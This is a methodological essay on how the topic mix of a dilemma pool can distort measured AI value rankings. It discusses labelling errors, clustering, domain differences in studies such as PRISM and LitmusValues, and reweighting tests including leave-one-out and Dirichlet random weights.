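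Topic could also confound studies of how models represent values internally. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) took 26,334 opening questions from real chat logs, chosen for their relevance to Schwartz's ten values. They compared a model's internal activity when its answers expressed a value with its activity when they didn't. Some of the units associated with achievement responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks, even where the text didn't mention achievement. Han and colleagues interpret this as the model recognizing contexts in which the value matters. But if questions about projects also lead to more achievement-related answers, the difference in activity could partly reflect the topic. The study doesn't rank values, and whether topic affected its results is an open question. Asking about achievement equally often in every topic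 would help answer it.

A grid designed to be balanced can become unbalanced when the dilemmas are generated and filtered. The writing model may refuse more requests in some cells than in others, or produce implausible stories for combinations such as hedonism and arms control. Han and colleagues hand-checked generated dilemmas in which values conflict directly and removed the poor ones. This improves quality, but if the poor dilemmas come mostly from a few cells, those cells end up with fewer dilemmas. The evaluator should count the dilemmas in every cell after the last filter and write replacements where there are too few.

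The list of topics is also a choice. If ten of the 30 topics are branches of medicine, medicine gets a third of the weight even in a balanced grid.

### Labelling the finished dilemmas

When nobody has fixed the topics in advance, researchers usually have a language model label each dilemma. Zhang and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each of eight topics: cybersecurity, biological weapons, chemical weapons, politics, child grooming, mental illness, philosophical reasoning, and ethics and moral reasoning. They took many of these from AI companies' usage policies. These labels help find sensitive questions, but they don't divide the whole pool into separate groups. A request for a paragraph about cloud computing may fit none of them, and a question about a politician's depression could fit two or three.

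Dilemmas with several topic labels need a counting rule, and different rules give different weights. Suppose 40 dilemmas are only medical, 40 are only legal, and 20 are both. Counting the mixed dilemmas in full under both topics gives each topic 60 entries, but the mixed dilemmas then supply a third of the entries despite being a fifth of the pool. Counting each one as half medical and half legal keeps the topics equal without counting any dilemma twice. Giving every dilemma one main topic could make the pool 60% medical if the labeller tends to put medicine first. The evaluator could also treat "medical and legal" as a separate cluster, which makes sense if the model behaves differently in those cases.

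A fixed list of labels can also miss a large topic. Chiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label each action with any of six risky behaviours, such as deception or power-seeking, or with a short description of its own if none of the six fitted. So many of these descriptions concerned privacy that they added privacy violation as a seventh category. If the model could only have labelled these actions "other", the results would not have shown that a substantial part of the pool concerned privacy.

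Labellers also make mistakes. The best figures on their error rates come from general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, not value dilemmas. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) describes BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks. A language model trained for the task sorted the items, and on validation sets it identified the subject correctly 87.1% of the time. The researchers checked that their results hold with up to 1.5% of the labels wrong, far below the model's 12.9% error rate for subjects.

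Errors of that size could hide a real difference between topics. Suppose a pool has 100 medical and 900 workplace dilemmas, each with one contest between honesty and harm avoidance. As in the earlier example, honesty wins 40% of the medical contests and 75% of the workplace ones. The labeller misses 13 of the medical dilemmas and wrongly labels 45 of the workplace ones medical. The "medical" group now has 132 dilemmas, a third of which are about the workplace. Honesty wins 52% of the contests in this group, so the evaluator would conclude that the model slightly favours honesty in medical dilemmas, when it actually favours harm avoidance.

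Some labelling errors follow a pattern, with harmless requests ending up under dangerous-sounding topics. In the pool that Zhang and colleagues built, the labeller put the request for a synthetic biology study plan under biological risk, although the labelling prompt was about biological weapons. It put a request for ordinary code in the programming language Rust under cybersecurity, possibly because the request involved a standard feature named "unsafe". If a labeller reacts to alarming words, a topic that sounds dangerous may consist largely of safe questions, and a model could appear to take risks there when it is only being helpful. Checking a random sample from every topic by hand would reveal this. The sample should include dilemmas with no label, since checking only the medical group can't find the medical dilemmas that the labeller missed.

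A dataset's name is an even weaker guide to its contents. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 65.1% of the English items in BenchHub fall outside the stated subjects of their original benchmarks. This result is about general benchmarks, but a pool of "medical ethics dilemmas" could similarly include items on other topics.

### Grouping by text similarity

An evaluator can use embeddings to group dilemmas without a list of topics. A clustering program groups texts whose embeddings lie close together, and the evaluator reads a few from each cluster to see what they have in common. This can reveal topics that nobody expected, but someone has to choose the number of clusters, or how close two texts must be to count as alike.

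Zhang and colleagues' examples of question pairs at different distances show how hard this choice is. They treat questions at least 0.4 apart as different enough to draw different responses from a model, and about 300,000 questions in their pool meet this standard. But in one pair at about that distance, both users are parents who have been offered a leading role at a start-up that would take 70 to 80 hours a week, and both have children who want them to coach soccer. Most people would say the two questions have the same topic. Even at 0.6, one example pairs a manager who must tell a team about poor quarterly results with a chief executive who must tell employees that the company is running out of money. The examples are only a rough guide, since the same pair of questions about crime statistics appears under both 0.5 and 0.3.

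The number of clusters can affect the ranking if the evaluator gives every cluster equal weight. With five clusters, all the medical dilemmas might fall into one and get 20% of the weight. With 20 clusters, they might split into six, including end-of-life care, drug trials and patient records, and get 30%. Weighting clusters by size avoids this, because splitting a cluster doesn't change how many dilemmas it contained. However, size weighting also keeps whatever topic mix the writing model produced.

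Grouping dilemmas by text similarity can also separate ones that have the same plot. The man on the cardiac ward and the pilot landing a damaged aircraft both have to cope with bad news, but one text is full of hospital words and the other of aviation words. If different models wrote different parts of the pool, some clusters may reflect the models' writing styles more than the dilemmas' subjects.

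### When domains are balanced and plots are not

Balancing a pool by domain doesn't balance its archetypes. Here is an invented pool with 100 dilemmas from each of four domains:

| Archetype | Medicine | Workplace | Law | Defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering a colleague's fraud | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 260 |
| Withholding bad news | 25 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Request for private records | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
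| Order that may be illegal | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

Each of the four domains has a quarter of the weight, but dilemmas with a fraud plot have 65% of it. Suppose that every dilemma contains one contest involving honesty, and that honesty wins 80% of the time in fraud dilemmas and 40% in the others, whatever the domain. Its win rate is then 66% overall, 64% in medicine, 68% in the workplace, and 66% in both law and defence.

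Honesty's rate would fall to 50% if the four archetypes had equal weight, and to 40% without the fraud plot. Reweighting the four domains, however, could only move the rate between 64% and 68%, because the same plot dominates each domain. An evaluator who looked only at domains would therefore wrongly conclude that the topic mix hardly matters.

A pool like this could easily result from seeds that repeat a few plots and a writing model that varies the setting. Grouping dilemmas by seed is then useful. It requires no labeller, so it has no label errors as long as the evaluator records which seed produced each dilemma. In AIRiskDilemmas, it would group the surviving dilemmas from each original question, and in Zhang and colleagues' pool, the neutral and biased versions of each question. But the groups are small, and different seeds may have almost the same plot, so seeds can't replace archetypes.

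No single grouping captures every kind of similarity, so an evaluator should repeat the analysis with several. A reasonable set would include domain, archetype, seed, and two or three text clusterings, perhaps with 10, 30 and 100 clusters for a pool of a few thousand dilemmas. If different models wrote the dilemmas, the evaluator should also group them by model. Dilemmas can also be grouped by who is affected, since Chiu and colleagues labelled each value by whether it concerned a human or an AI.

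Finer groupings leave fewer contests in each group. With 25 contests between two values, a win rate has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so some groups will appear to differ by chance. For its model tests, BenchHub merged categories with fewer than 80 examples into a miscellaneous group. Merging gives steadier figures, but it can combine dilemmas in which the model behaves very differently.

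The evaluator should choose the groupings and the minimum group size before looking at the rankings, and report the results for every grouping. If honesty stays first when the domains are reweighted but falls to third when the archetypes are, readers need both results and a table like the one above to show why they differ.

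## How far value priorities differ between domains

Few evaluations publish a model's win rates by domain, which are needed to tell how far a new topic mix could change the model's value ranking. Seulki Lee tested eight models on the PRISM benchmark and published some of these rates in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, a working paper from April 2026.

### What PRISM found

PRISM ranks Schwartz's ten values, so it doesn't cover honesty or privacy. Universalism (protecting the welfare of all people and of nature) and security (safety and stability) ranked highest. Benevolence concerns the welfare of people close to you, and self-direction is the freedom to think and act for yourself.

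For this run, Lee's grid had only three levels of severity and three deadlines, with five versions of each combination. This gives 14,175 value scenarios per model, 2,025 in each domain. Of the 366,120 responses the paper reports, only 113,400 are first-time value choices. The total also includes retests and questions about which evidence and sources the models prefer. Most of the eight models are small, inexpensive ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, so the same companies' strongest models may behave differently.

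Across all seven domains, four models ranked universalism first and four ranked security first. The table compares the overall win rates with those in the defence domain.

| Model | Universalism, overall | Security, overall | Universalism, defence | Security, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.2% | 77.7% | 96.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.1% | 86.0% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.9% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 96.3% |
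| Qwen 3.5 35B | 93.6% | 88.7% | 84.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | 86.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% | 98.0% |
| Mimo V2 Flash | 85.5% | 89.7% | 75.8% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 86.0% | 97.0% | 81.5% | 99.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 73.8% | 88.9% | 66.4% | 95.1% |

In defence, security comes first for six of the eight models, with win rates from 95.1% to 99.8%. Four of the six already put security first overall, and only DeepSeek and Qwen change their top value. Security's win rate rises by 3 to 9 points from a level usually close to 90%, a smaller change than the dramatic restructuring Lee describes.

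Defence differs more from medicine, where universalism comes first for six of the eight models, compared with only two in defence. At least four models therefore put universalism first in medicine and security first in defence. Universalism also comes first for six models in counselling and for four each in business, technology and education. In law the number appears to be five, although the paper's text mentions only that security and conformity rise there.

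Education is the one domain where some models put a different value first. Grok's top value there is self-direction, at a rate of 91.9% compared with 76.9% overall. Gemini's is benevolence, at 85.4% compared with 74.7% overall.

Lee gives complete results in two domains for only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Value | Overall | Medicine | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 92.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
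| Security | 77.7% | 68.4% | 84.4% |
| Benevolence | 70.9% | 60.5% | 75.2% |
| Self-direction | 64.3% | 72.8% | 43.7% |
| Tradition | 45.4% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Conformity | 43.8% | 33.8% | 60.0% |
| Achievement | 37.7% | 26.9% | 37.7% |
| Stimulation | 32.3% | 39.2% | 22.1% |
| Hedonism | 28.2% | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| Power | 5.3% | 2.5% | 11.9% |

Hedonism's win rate is 21.2 points higher in medicine than overall, and security's is 9.3 points lower. Lee suggests that medical dilemmas make quality of life a legitimate concern and that patients' wishes take priority over safety. Comparing medicine with the overall rates understates these differences, because medicine makes up a seventh of the overall rates. Compared with the average of the other six domains, hedonism's win rate in medicine is 24.7 points higher and security's is 10.9 points lower.

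The model's value rankings differ even more between medicine and defence. Self-direction drops from second place in medicine to sixth in defence, and conformity rises from eighth to fourth. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.56. Universalism ranks first and power last in both domains, so comparing only the top value would show no difference.

A value's rank can also stay the same while its win rate changes a lot. Power wins 42.8% of the time overall and 65.9% in defence, but it is Grok's fifth value in both.

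Each value has 405 contests per domain, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the choices are independent. If the five versions of a scenario always produced the same choice, there would be only 81 independent results and the standard error would be 5.6 points. Hedonism's rise in medicine is far too large to be chance under either assumption. Claude Haiku's two-point rise in universalism in medicine could easily be chance, and so could the 1.5-point lead that keeps universalism first for Gemma in defence.

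All eight models also chose security more often for urgent decisions than for long-term ones, by 2.6 to 21.4 points. For some models, urgency must have a bigger effect than moving to defence, where the largest rise over the overall rate was 9.1 points. PRISM uses the same deadlines in every domain, so urgency can't explain its domain differences. In a pool without that balance, models might show a strong preference for security in hospital dilemmas mainly because more of those dilemmas are emergencies.

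Lee also reports that defence "sharpens" every model's priorities, because value entropy, which measures how evenly a model's choices are spread over the ten values, is lower in defence than overall for all eight models. But averaging over domains makes choices look more evenly spread. If a value wins 95% of its contests in one domain and 55% in another, its average of 75% looks less decisive than the 95%. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the domains' entropies, so a typical domain would look sharper than the whole. Without the figures for the other six domains, readers can't tell whether defence is unusual.

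### How far to trust the PRISM figures

If every value is paired with every other equally often, the ten win rates must add up to about 500%. Every complete list in the paper comes within 2.5 points of that total, so the published tables pass this basic check.

However, outsiders can't check the rates against the responses. Lee, the sole author, heads the organization that runs the benchmark. The organization has not released the scenario texts or scoring algorithms. An earlier preprint, *AI Integrity and the PRISM Framework* (2026), points to a downloadable dataset from a previous run with ten models. That dataset also contains 113,400 value choices, so the two runs are easy to confuse.

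Some details of the April paper are inconsistent. Its text ranks self-direction third for Grok in one place and second in another. Lee describes a retest after three to four weeks, but first accessed two of the models on 9 and 10 April and gives 10 April as the end of the study. These could be writing errors, but ruling out anything worse would require the unpublished records.

Lee also overstates the evidence for the models' consistency. Lee tested five versions of each combination of value pair, domain, severity and deadline, and takes the resulting "100% majority consistency" as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences. This measure only requires at least three of the five choices to agree, which always happens when there are two options, so random choices would also score 100%.

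The models gave the same result all five times in 57.4% to 69.2% of sets, compared with about 6% expected from coin flips. When Lee gave them identical prompts a second time, they repeated their choice in 91.7% to 98.6% of cases. Both measurements cover only four of the seven domains.

Lee concludes from the gap between these two ranges that the models are stable when a prompt is repeated but sensitive to how the story is told. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because five answers are less likely to all agree than two are. When five answers split four to one, six of the ten possible pairs still agree, and when they split three to two, four pairs do. Two versions of a scenario must therefore have produced the same choice between 74% and 88% of the time. That is still below the retest figures, so how the story is told does seem to matter, but the effect is much smaller than Lee's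 percentages suggest.

Models were most consistent on pairs such as hedonism and universalism, and least consistent on pairs such as security and universalism. Lee attributes this to how close the values are on Schwartz's circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives. But in the order given in the paper, security is farther from universalism (four steps) than hedonism is (three). A simpler explanation is that models nearly always choose universalism over hedonism but favour security and universalism about equally, so small details of the story can change their choice. Security and universalism are also the two values whose order divides the eight models four against four.

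### Rankings by context in LitmusValues and on Reddit

A different measure of stability comes from Chiu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 under the title *LitmusValues*. They looked at how well a model's value ranks agreed across the five most common contexts in AIRiskDilemmas, such as healthcare and education. Their measure was Krippendorff's α, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance:

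α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 when the ranks are identical and about 0 when they agree no better than chance. In the earlier table of five values in two pools, honesty fell from first to third while harm avoidance and privacy each moved up a place. The squared differences in rank are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1.2. Two ranks drawn at random from the ten in the table have an average squared difference of 4.44. So α is 1 − 1.2/4.44, or 0.73, close to the Spearman's rho of 0.7 for the same table.

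Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an α of 0.762, and GPT-4o had 0.692. If Chiu and colleagues also used squared rank differences, a value's rank typically differed between two contexts by about three places out of 16 for Claude, and by between three and four for GPT-4o. Part of that difference is probably due to chance, since each context contains only a fraction of the 3,000 dilemmas. The figures also leave out the four least common contexts, where the ranks may have differed more.

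Chiu and colleagues used these results to argue that a model's choices show its value priorities more consistently than its statements do. They asked the same two models directly which of two values was more important, using five wordings. Agreement across the wordings was 0.550 for Claude and 0.629 for GPT-4o. The rankings based on choices therefore changed less between contexts than the stated rankings changed between wordings, though for GPT-4o the difference is small.

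Whether a value concerned humans or other AIs seems to have affected its rank more than context did. Chiu and colleagues computed separate ratings for the two cases across ten models, and some values moved far within the list of 16. On average, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans, privacy 5.9 and professionalism 4.7. Communication ranked 6.3 places higher when it concerned AIs, creativity 4.7 and truthfulness 3.8.

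Chiu and colleagues suggest that justice and privacy may rank lower for AIs because it isn't clear what those values mean for an AI. If an evaluator replaced healthcare dilemmas about patients with ones about AI systems monitoring each other, justice could rank lower and truthfulness higher, even though the number of healthcare dilemmas stayed the same.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are old models, and their α values are not a reliable description of current ones. The results still show that a standard pipeline, applied to widely used models, could produce noticeably different rankings from different parts of the same pool. They also provide a baseline for evaluating newer models. Among the ten models, the more capable ones tended to rank values more similarly for humans and AIs (a correlation of 0.85), so the gap between the two rankings may be smaller in newer models.

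Such shifts also appear in dilemmas taken from Reddit. Chen and colleagues compared three models' choices on posts from the four advice forums. All three favoured security and stability significantly more often on the women's forum than on the career forum, and exploration and growth significantly less often (p-values from 0.004 to 0.04). Four values and six pairs of forums give 24 comparisons per model, so about one would reach significance by chance. The fact that all three models shifted in the same direction is stronger evidence, although they were answering the same posts.

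The broad order of values was more stable. On every forum, the models generally preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection, and only DeepSeek's result on the men's forum could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.10). As with Claude Haiku in PRISM, values far apart in the ranking kept their order while the strength of particular preferences changed.

### Changing the task instead of the topic

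The same question can also come up in different tasks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) gave five models the same pairs of options as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices.

The study used the same method of forced choices between pairs, but the options were countries or outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving a sum of money. It is therefore not direct evidence about rankings of values like honesty.

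In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has better "vibes". Changing the task significantly changed their choices in 37% of 300 comparisons. Trhlik and colleagues checked this against ordinary noise using one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, for which the figure was also 37%. Rewording the task significantly changed that model's choices in 10% of comparisons. Changing the temperature, which controls randomness, did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance at their significance threshold.

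The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including nuclear war, a cure for Alzheimer's disease and small gifts of money. The five tasks produced similar rankings, with an average Spearman's rho of 0.96. Almost any two rankings that put nuclear war near the bottom and a cure for a terrible disease near the top will correlate highly, so this average is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. For outcomes about human life alone, the average was 0.88, and it fell to 0.71 for each model's least similar pair of tasks. Overall, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

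Trhlik and colleagues also gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it to "no change", which was set to zero. Dividing one utility by another gives an exchange rate. If preventing a death had a utility of 6 and receiving a million dollars had a utility of 2, the rate would be 3. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap is noise, since five estimates of the same rate would also differ. The average ratio between two tasks, which doesn't use only the highest and lowest rates, was 1.55 for the median pair of outcomes.

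A change in exchange rates can reverse the order of two outcomes that are close in value. When the task was a school essay, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing a single death in six of the seven world regions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It ranked higher in two regions when the task was the video script, and in none for the other tasks.

An evaluator could balance a pool by topic and still miss this effect, because most pools present every dilemma in the same way. To measure it, the evaluator would have to run the same dilemmas inside other tasks. A bare question isn't neutral, since the version with no task in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* gave the second most unusual rankings of outcomes, after the Reddit post.

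Evaluators also can't assume that stronger models are steadier. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least sensitive. LitmusValues found the opposite trend, with more capable models treating humans and AIs more alike. The two studies varied different things, so both findings could be true.

### Inconsistency or sensitivity to circumstances?

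Claude Haiku ranks self-direction second in medicine and sixth in defence. This could be a defect or a reasonable response to the difference between patients and soldiers.

Lee's companion paper, *AI Integrity* (2026), leans towards the first reading. It classes a model's value hierarchy as surface-level if the model answers repeated prompts consistently but changes its choice with the story. This matters in practice because people use value rankings to predict what a model will do, and a ranking that changes with each retelling is of little use for that.

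Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, assume that having a value requires some consistency. They tested models' consistency with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Rewording a question should leave the answer unchanged, but they expected less agreement between different questions on one topic, because someone may oppose euthanasia morally without wanting it to be illegal. The larger models were at least as consistent as the 165 people surveyed. Both the people and the fine-tuned models changed their answers more on euthanasia than on women's rights. The models are now old, but the comparison still shows that people aren't perfectly consistent either.

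Moore and colleagues also note that consistency isn't always the right goal, and other researchers emphasize this point more. *Model vs. User* (2026) treats values as dependent on the person and the context, with no single correct order, so either of two opposed values may be appropriate in a given conversation. On this view, ranking security equally high in a hospice and on a military base would be a flaw in a model.

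Evidence from medicine supports this view. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. They drew on a widely used framework whose four values (autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice) are deliberately unranked. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes from the 25 physicians who answered.

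As a group, the physicians gave autonomy more weight than justice or avoiding harm. Claude Haiku's medical results in PRISM look somewhat similar, since self-direction rises and security falls. The match is loose because the two studies define their values differently and Chandak and colleagues didn't ask the physicians about anything outside medicine. Still, the similarity is some evidence that the model's shift follows a priority that doctors share.

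The same study shows why agreement on a retest isn't a sign of good judgement. Chandak and colleagues asked each of 12 models every question ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases, and the models' answers were no less consistent where the physicians disagreed.

A model that chooses differently across PRISM's five versions of a dilemma may not be inconsistent, because the stories themselves may contain good reasons for different choices. Each model wrote its own stories from an outline that fixed little beyond the values, domain, severity and deadline. For example, one version of the cardiac ward dilemma might have a patient who could die of shock before morning, while another has a patient who is out of danger and keeps asking for his brother. A model could consistently lie to the first and tell the truth to the second, but PRISM would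 count the pair as a disagreement.

Hedonism may also mean different things in different domains. In a hospital, it may mean pain relief, or letting a dying man eat what he likes. In a defence ministry, it may mean an officer wanting to be at a party instead of at work. If so, the 31.7-point gap in hedonism's win rate between Claude Haiku's medical and defence dilemmas reflects which pleasures the dilemmas involved more than how much the model values pleasure.

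But circumstances can be used to excuse too much, since someone who has seen the answers can nearly always find a difference between two situations. An evaluator can prevent this by deciding beforehand which facts should matter, such as who bears the risk and what they agreed to. The evaluator could then place a colleague's fraud in a hospital's purchasing office and in a software company's, with the same sum stolen and the same harm to others. If the model reports one colleague and protects the other, the setting is influencing its choice without a good reason. The evaluator should also change one relevant fact within a single setting to check that the model responds when it should.

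The study by Trhlik and colleagues comes closer to such a test than PRISM does, because the options stay the same while the task changes. There is no obvious reason why preventing a death should matter less than preventing AI self-modification in a school essay, so the inconsistency reading fits these results better. But a model might be guessing what opinion the user wants in a Reddit post, and Trhlik and colleagues did not separate such guesses from changes in the model's own preferences.

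Which of the two readings fits PRISM's domain differences depends on what the stories said. The fall in self-direction would be easy to justify if Claude Haiku's medical dilemmas were mostly about competent adults refusing treatment and its defence dilemmas were about recruits ignoring safety orders, but not if the two sets of stories differed only in setting. Lee has not released the texts that could settle this.

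## Reweighting topics and finding where a ranking reverses

Readers can use PRISM's published win rates to calculate how a different mix of domains would change its rankings, even without the stories. An evaluator with full records can do the same for any pool.

### The procedure

The evaluator works from one saved set of answers and doesn't rerun the model, because the model might answer some dilemmas differently the second time. It would then be unclear whether a value had moved in the ranking because of the new weights or the new answers. For each contest, the evaluator needs to know the two values, the winner and the topic.

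The next step is to compute each value's results within each topic. Suppose honesty wins 40% of its medical contests against harm avoidance, 75% of its workplace ones and 55% of its legal ones. Half the contests are medical, 30% come from the workplace and 20% are legal, so honesty wins 53.5% overall and ranks above harm avoidance. The evaluator then chooses new weights and averages the same three rates again:

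| Weights | Medicine | Workplace | Law | Honesty's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 50% | 30% | 20% | 53.5% |
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| One hospital's messages | 90% | 0% | 10% | 41.5% |
| Without medicine | 0% | 60% | 40% | 67.0% |
| Without the workplace | 71.4% | 0% | 28.6% | 44.3% |
| Without law | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 53.1% |

Finally, the evaluator compares the new rankings with the original and, for a full list of values, reports the rank correlation, the top value, the pairs that changed places and the size of the leads.

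Reweighting Bradley–Terry scores requires refitting the model with each contest weighted by its topic's new share divided by its old share. To match the hospital's mix, each medical contest counts 1.8 times, each legal contest counts half, and workplace contests are dropped. Averaging separate Bradley–Terry scores from each topic would generally give a different result, because the chance of winning doesn't rise linearly with the difference in strength.

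### Equal weights and weights for a stated use

Weighting topics equally shows whether a ranking depends on which topics got the most dilemmas. In the example, equal weighting increases honesty's lead from 3.5 points over the halfway mark to 6.7, so the lead didn't depend on the large medical share. Equal weighting is reasonable when nobody has a better mix to propose, but the result depends on the list of topics, so the evaluator should settle the list first.

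*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark that measures ability rather than values, tested whether 12 language models could tell how urgently a patient needs care, on a four-level scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Emergencies made up half of the 527 clear cases. When Linzmayer and colleagues gave the four levels equal weight, every model's accuracy fell, because the models were more accurate on emergencies than on the mildest cases. The ranking changed less, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82 between the original and reweighted orders and no model moving more than three places.

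For a hospital that plans to use a model, weighting topics by how often they occur in its patients' conflicts between honesty and harm avoidance is better than weighting them equally. The hospital can estimate these weights by labeling a sample of patients' messages in the same way as the pool and counting the conflicts under each topic. In the example, 90% of the conflicts are medical and 10% are legal, and harm avoidance ranks above honesty with those weights.

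The count doesn't have to be exact. In a mix of only medical and legal conflicts, honesty leads if medicine makes up less than a third. A hospital whose sample puts the medical share at 90% could be off by 50 percentage points and still correctly conclude that honesty doesn't lead.

A bigger worry is that the pool's medical dilemmas may not resemble the hospital's. If a model wrote every dilemma to be hard to decide, but the patients' conflicts are mostly easy, honesty's win rate in medical dilemmas at the hospital may be far from 40%, and reweighting the topics wouldn't correct that.

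### Leaving out one topic at a time

Another test sets one topic's weight to zero and scales up the others to compensate, then repeats this for every topic. This is the quickest way to check whether a result depends on a single topic. Honesty keeps its lead when either the medical or the legal dilemmas are dropped but loses it when the workplace ones are, so a reader who thinks the workplace dilemmas were badly written has good reason to doubt the ranking.

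Linzmayer and colleagues applied this test to the five sources of their medical cases. Dropping 180 posts in which Reddit users asked doctors for advice changed the ranking most. GPT-5-mini fell from third place to eighth, and tau between the new ranking and the full one was 0.76. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last. Dropping any of the three smallest sources moved no model by more than one place.

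GPT-5-mini fell five places even though its accuracy hardly changed. Calculations from the published accuracies put it at 78.0% with the Reddit posts and about 77.8% without them. Most of the other models had done worse on the Reddit posts than on the other cases, so their averages rose when the posts were removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rose from 70.8% to about 80%. Without the posts, only about three percentage points separated third place from eighth.

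HealthBench was the largest source, with nearly half of the clear cases, but dropping it had less effect and moved no model more than three places. Accuracy varied more on the Reddit posts, from 37% to 85%, so they did more to separate the models. The number of dilemmas in a topic is thus a poor guide to how much the topic affects a ranking.

Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the rankings are broadly stable, although some middle positions depend on the mix of cases. Their conclusion seems fair for someone choosing the best of the 12 models, but it is less reassuring for someone choosing between GPT-5-mini and the models just below it.

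This test can miss topics that change the ranking only when they are removed together. Suppose medical and counselling dilemmas both strongly favour self-direction, and either set is enough to keep it in second place. Removing one set at a time leaves the ranking unchanged, so the evaluator may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Seven domains form only 21 pairs, so removing each pair as well takes little extra work.

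### Random weights

Equal weights and a hospital's weights are two of infinitely many possible topic mixes. An evaluator can test a ranking across a wide range of mixes by drawing thousands of sets of weights at random, recomputing the ranking for each, and counting how often it changes.

The usual source of random weights is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. In its simplest form it has one setting, the concentration parameter α, and the probability density of a set of weights w₁ to w_K is proportional to

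w₁^(α−1) × w₂^(α−1) × … × w_K^(α−1)

When α is 1, every exponent is zero and all possible mixes are equally likely, including very uneven ones. With six topics, the largest weight averages 41%. Higher values of α keep the weights close to equal, and values below 1 tend to give nearly all the weight to one or two topics.

In the honesty example, harm avoidance leads in 19% of draws when α is 1 and in fewer than 1% when α is 10. As α approaches 0, the share approaches a third, because nearly all the weight in each draw goes to one topic, and medicine is the only one of the three in which harm avoidance leads.

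In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) ran this test on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranked language models by ability, using their average score on six benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. They used scores for 4,576 models and drew 10,000 sets of weights with α at 1, then repeated the test with other values of α. The middle column of the table gives the standard deviation of a single benchmark's weight, calculated from the formula for the distribution.

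| α | Spread of each weight around 16.7% | Draws with a new leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 10 | 5 points | 12% |

Twenty-three models ranked first in at least one draw with α = 1. The model that leads under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

The 38% figure depends on α, and nobody has shown that real users' priorities follow a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, so it isn't the probability that the original leader is wrong. It also doesn't measure how often a value ranking would change, because thousands of models, many of them close variants of one another, compete for first place on the leaderboard. A value ranking has perhaps ten or twenty candidates, and the top one may lead by a wide margin.

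An evaluator with a rough idea of the right mix can centre the draws on it by giving each topic its own parameter. For the hospital, with parameters of 18 for medicine and 2 for law, the draws would average 90% medical, and most would fall between about 75% and 98%. The evaluator can see whether the ranking holds across the mixes the hospital thinks plausible.

Random weights can mislead when topics overlap. Two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a Spearman's rho of 0.96. Together they had a third of the weight, so the ability they share counted twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth, although tau with the original ranking was still 0.95. A pool with separate medical and counselling topics could similarly give double weight to one pattern of choices.

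Sha and Zhao measure this overlap with a quantity they call effective dimensionality. They split the variation in scores into independent directions, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and calculate

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The result is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 6 if it is spread evenly over six. It was 1.7 for the leaderboard's six scores and 1.1 for the 14 subjects within MMLU-Pro. Giving biology more weight than economics would therefore hardly change a ranking of models on MMLU-Pro. Someone evaluating AI values could run the same check on many models' win rates by domain before deciding how many topics to weight separately.

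Sha and Zhao also compared smaller sets of benchmarks. The best set of four gave a tau of 0.94 with the full ranking, and the worst gave 0.76. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. But leaving out a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so they are comparing large changes in weight with moderate ones.

### Topics with no dilemmas

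None of these methods can add weight to a topic that the pool doesn't cover. If a pool has no defence dilemmas, there are no answers to count more heavily, and calculating the multiplier would mean dividing by zero. The same problem arises when no dilemma in a topic pits a given pair of values against each other.

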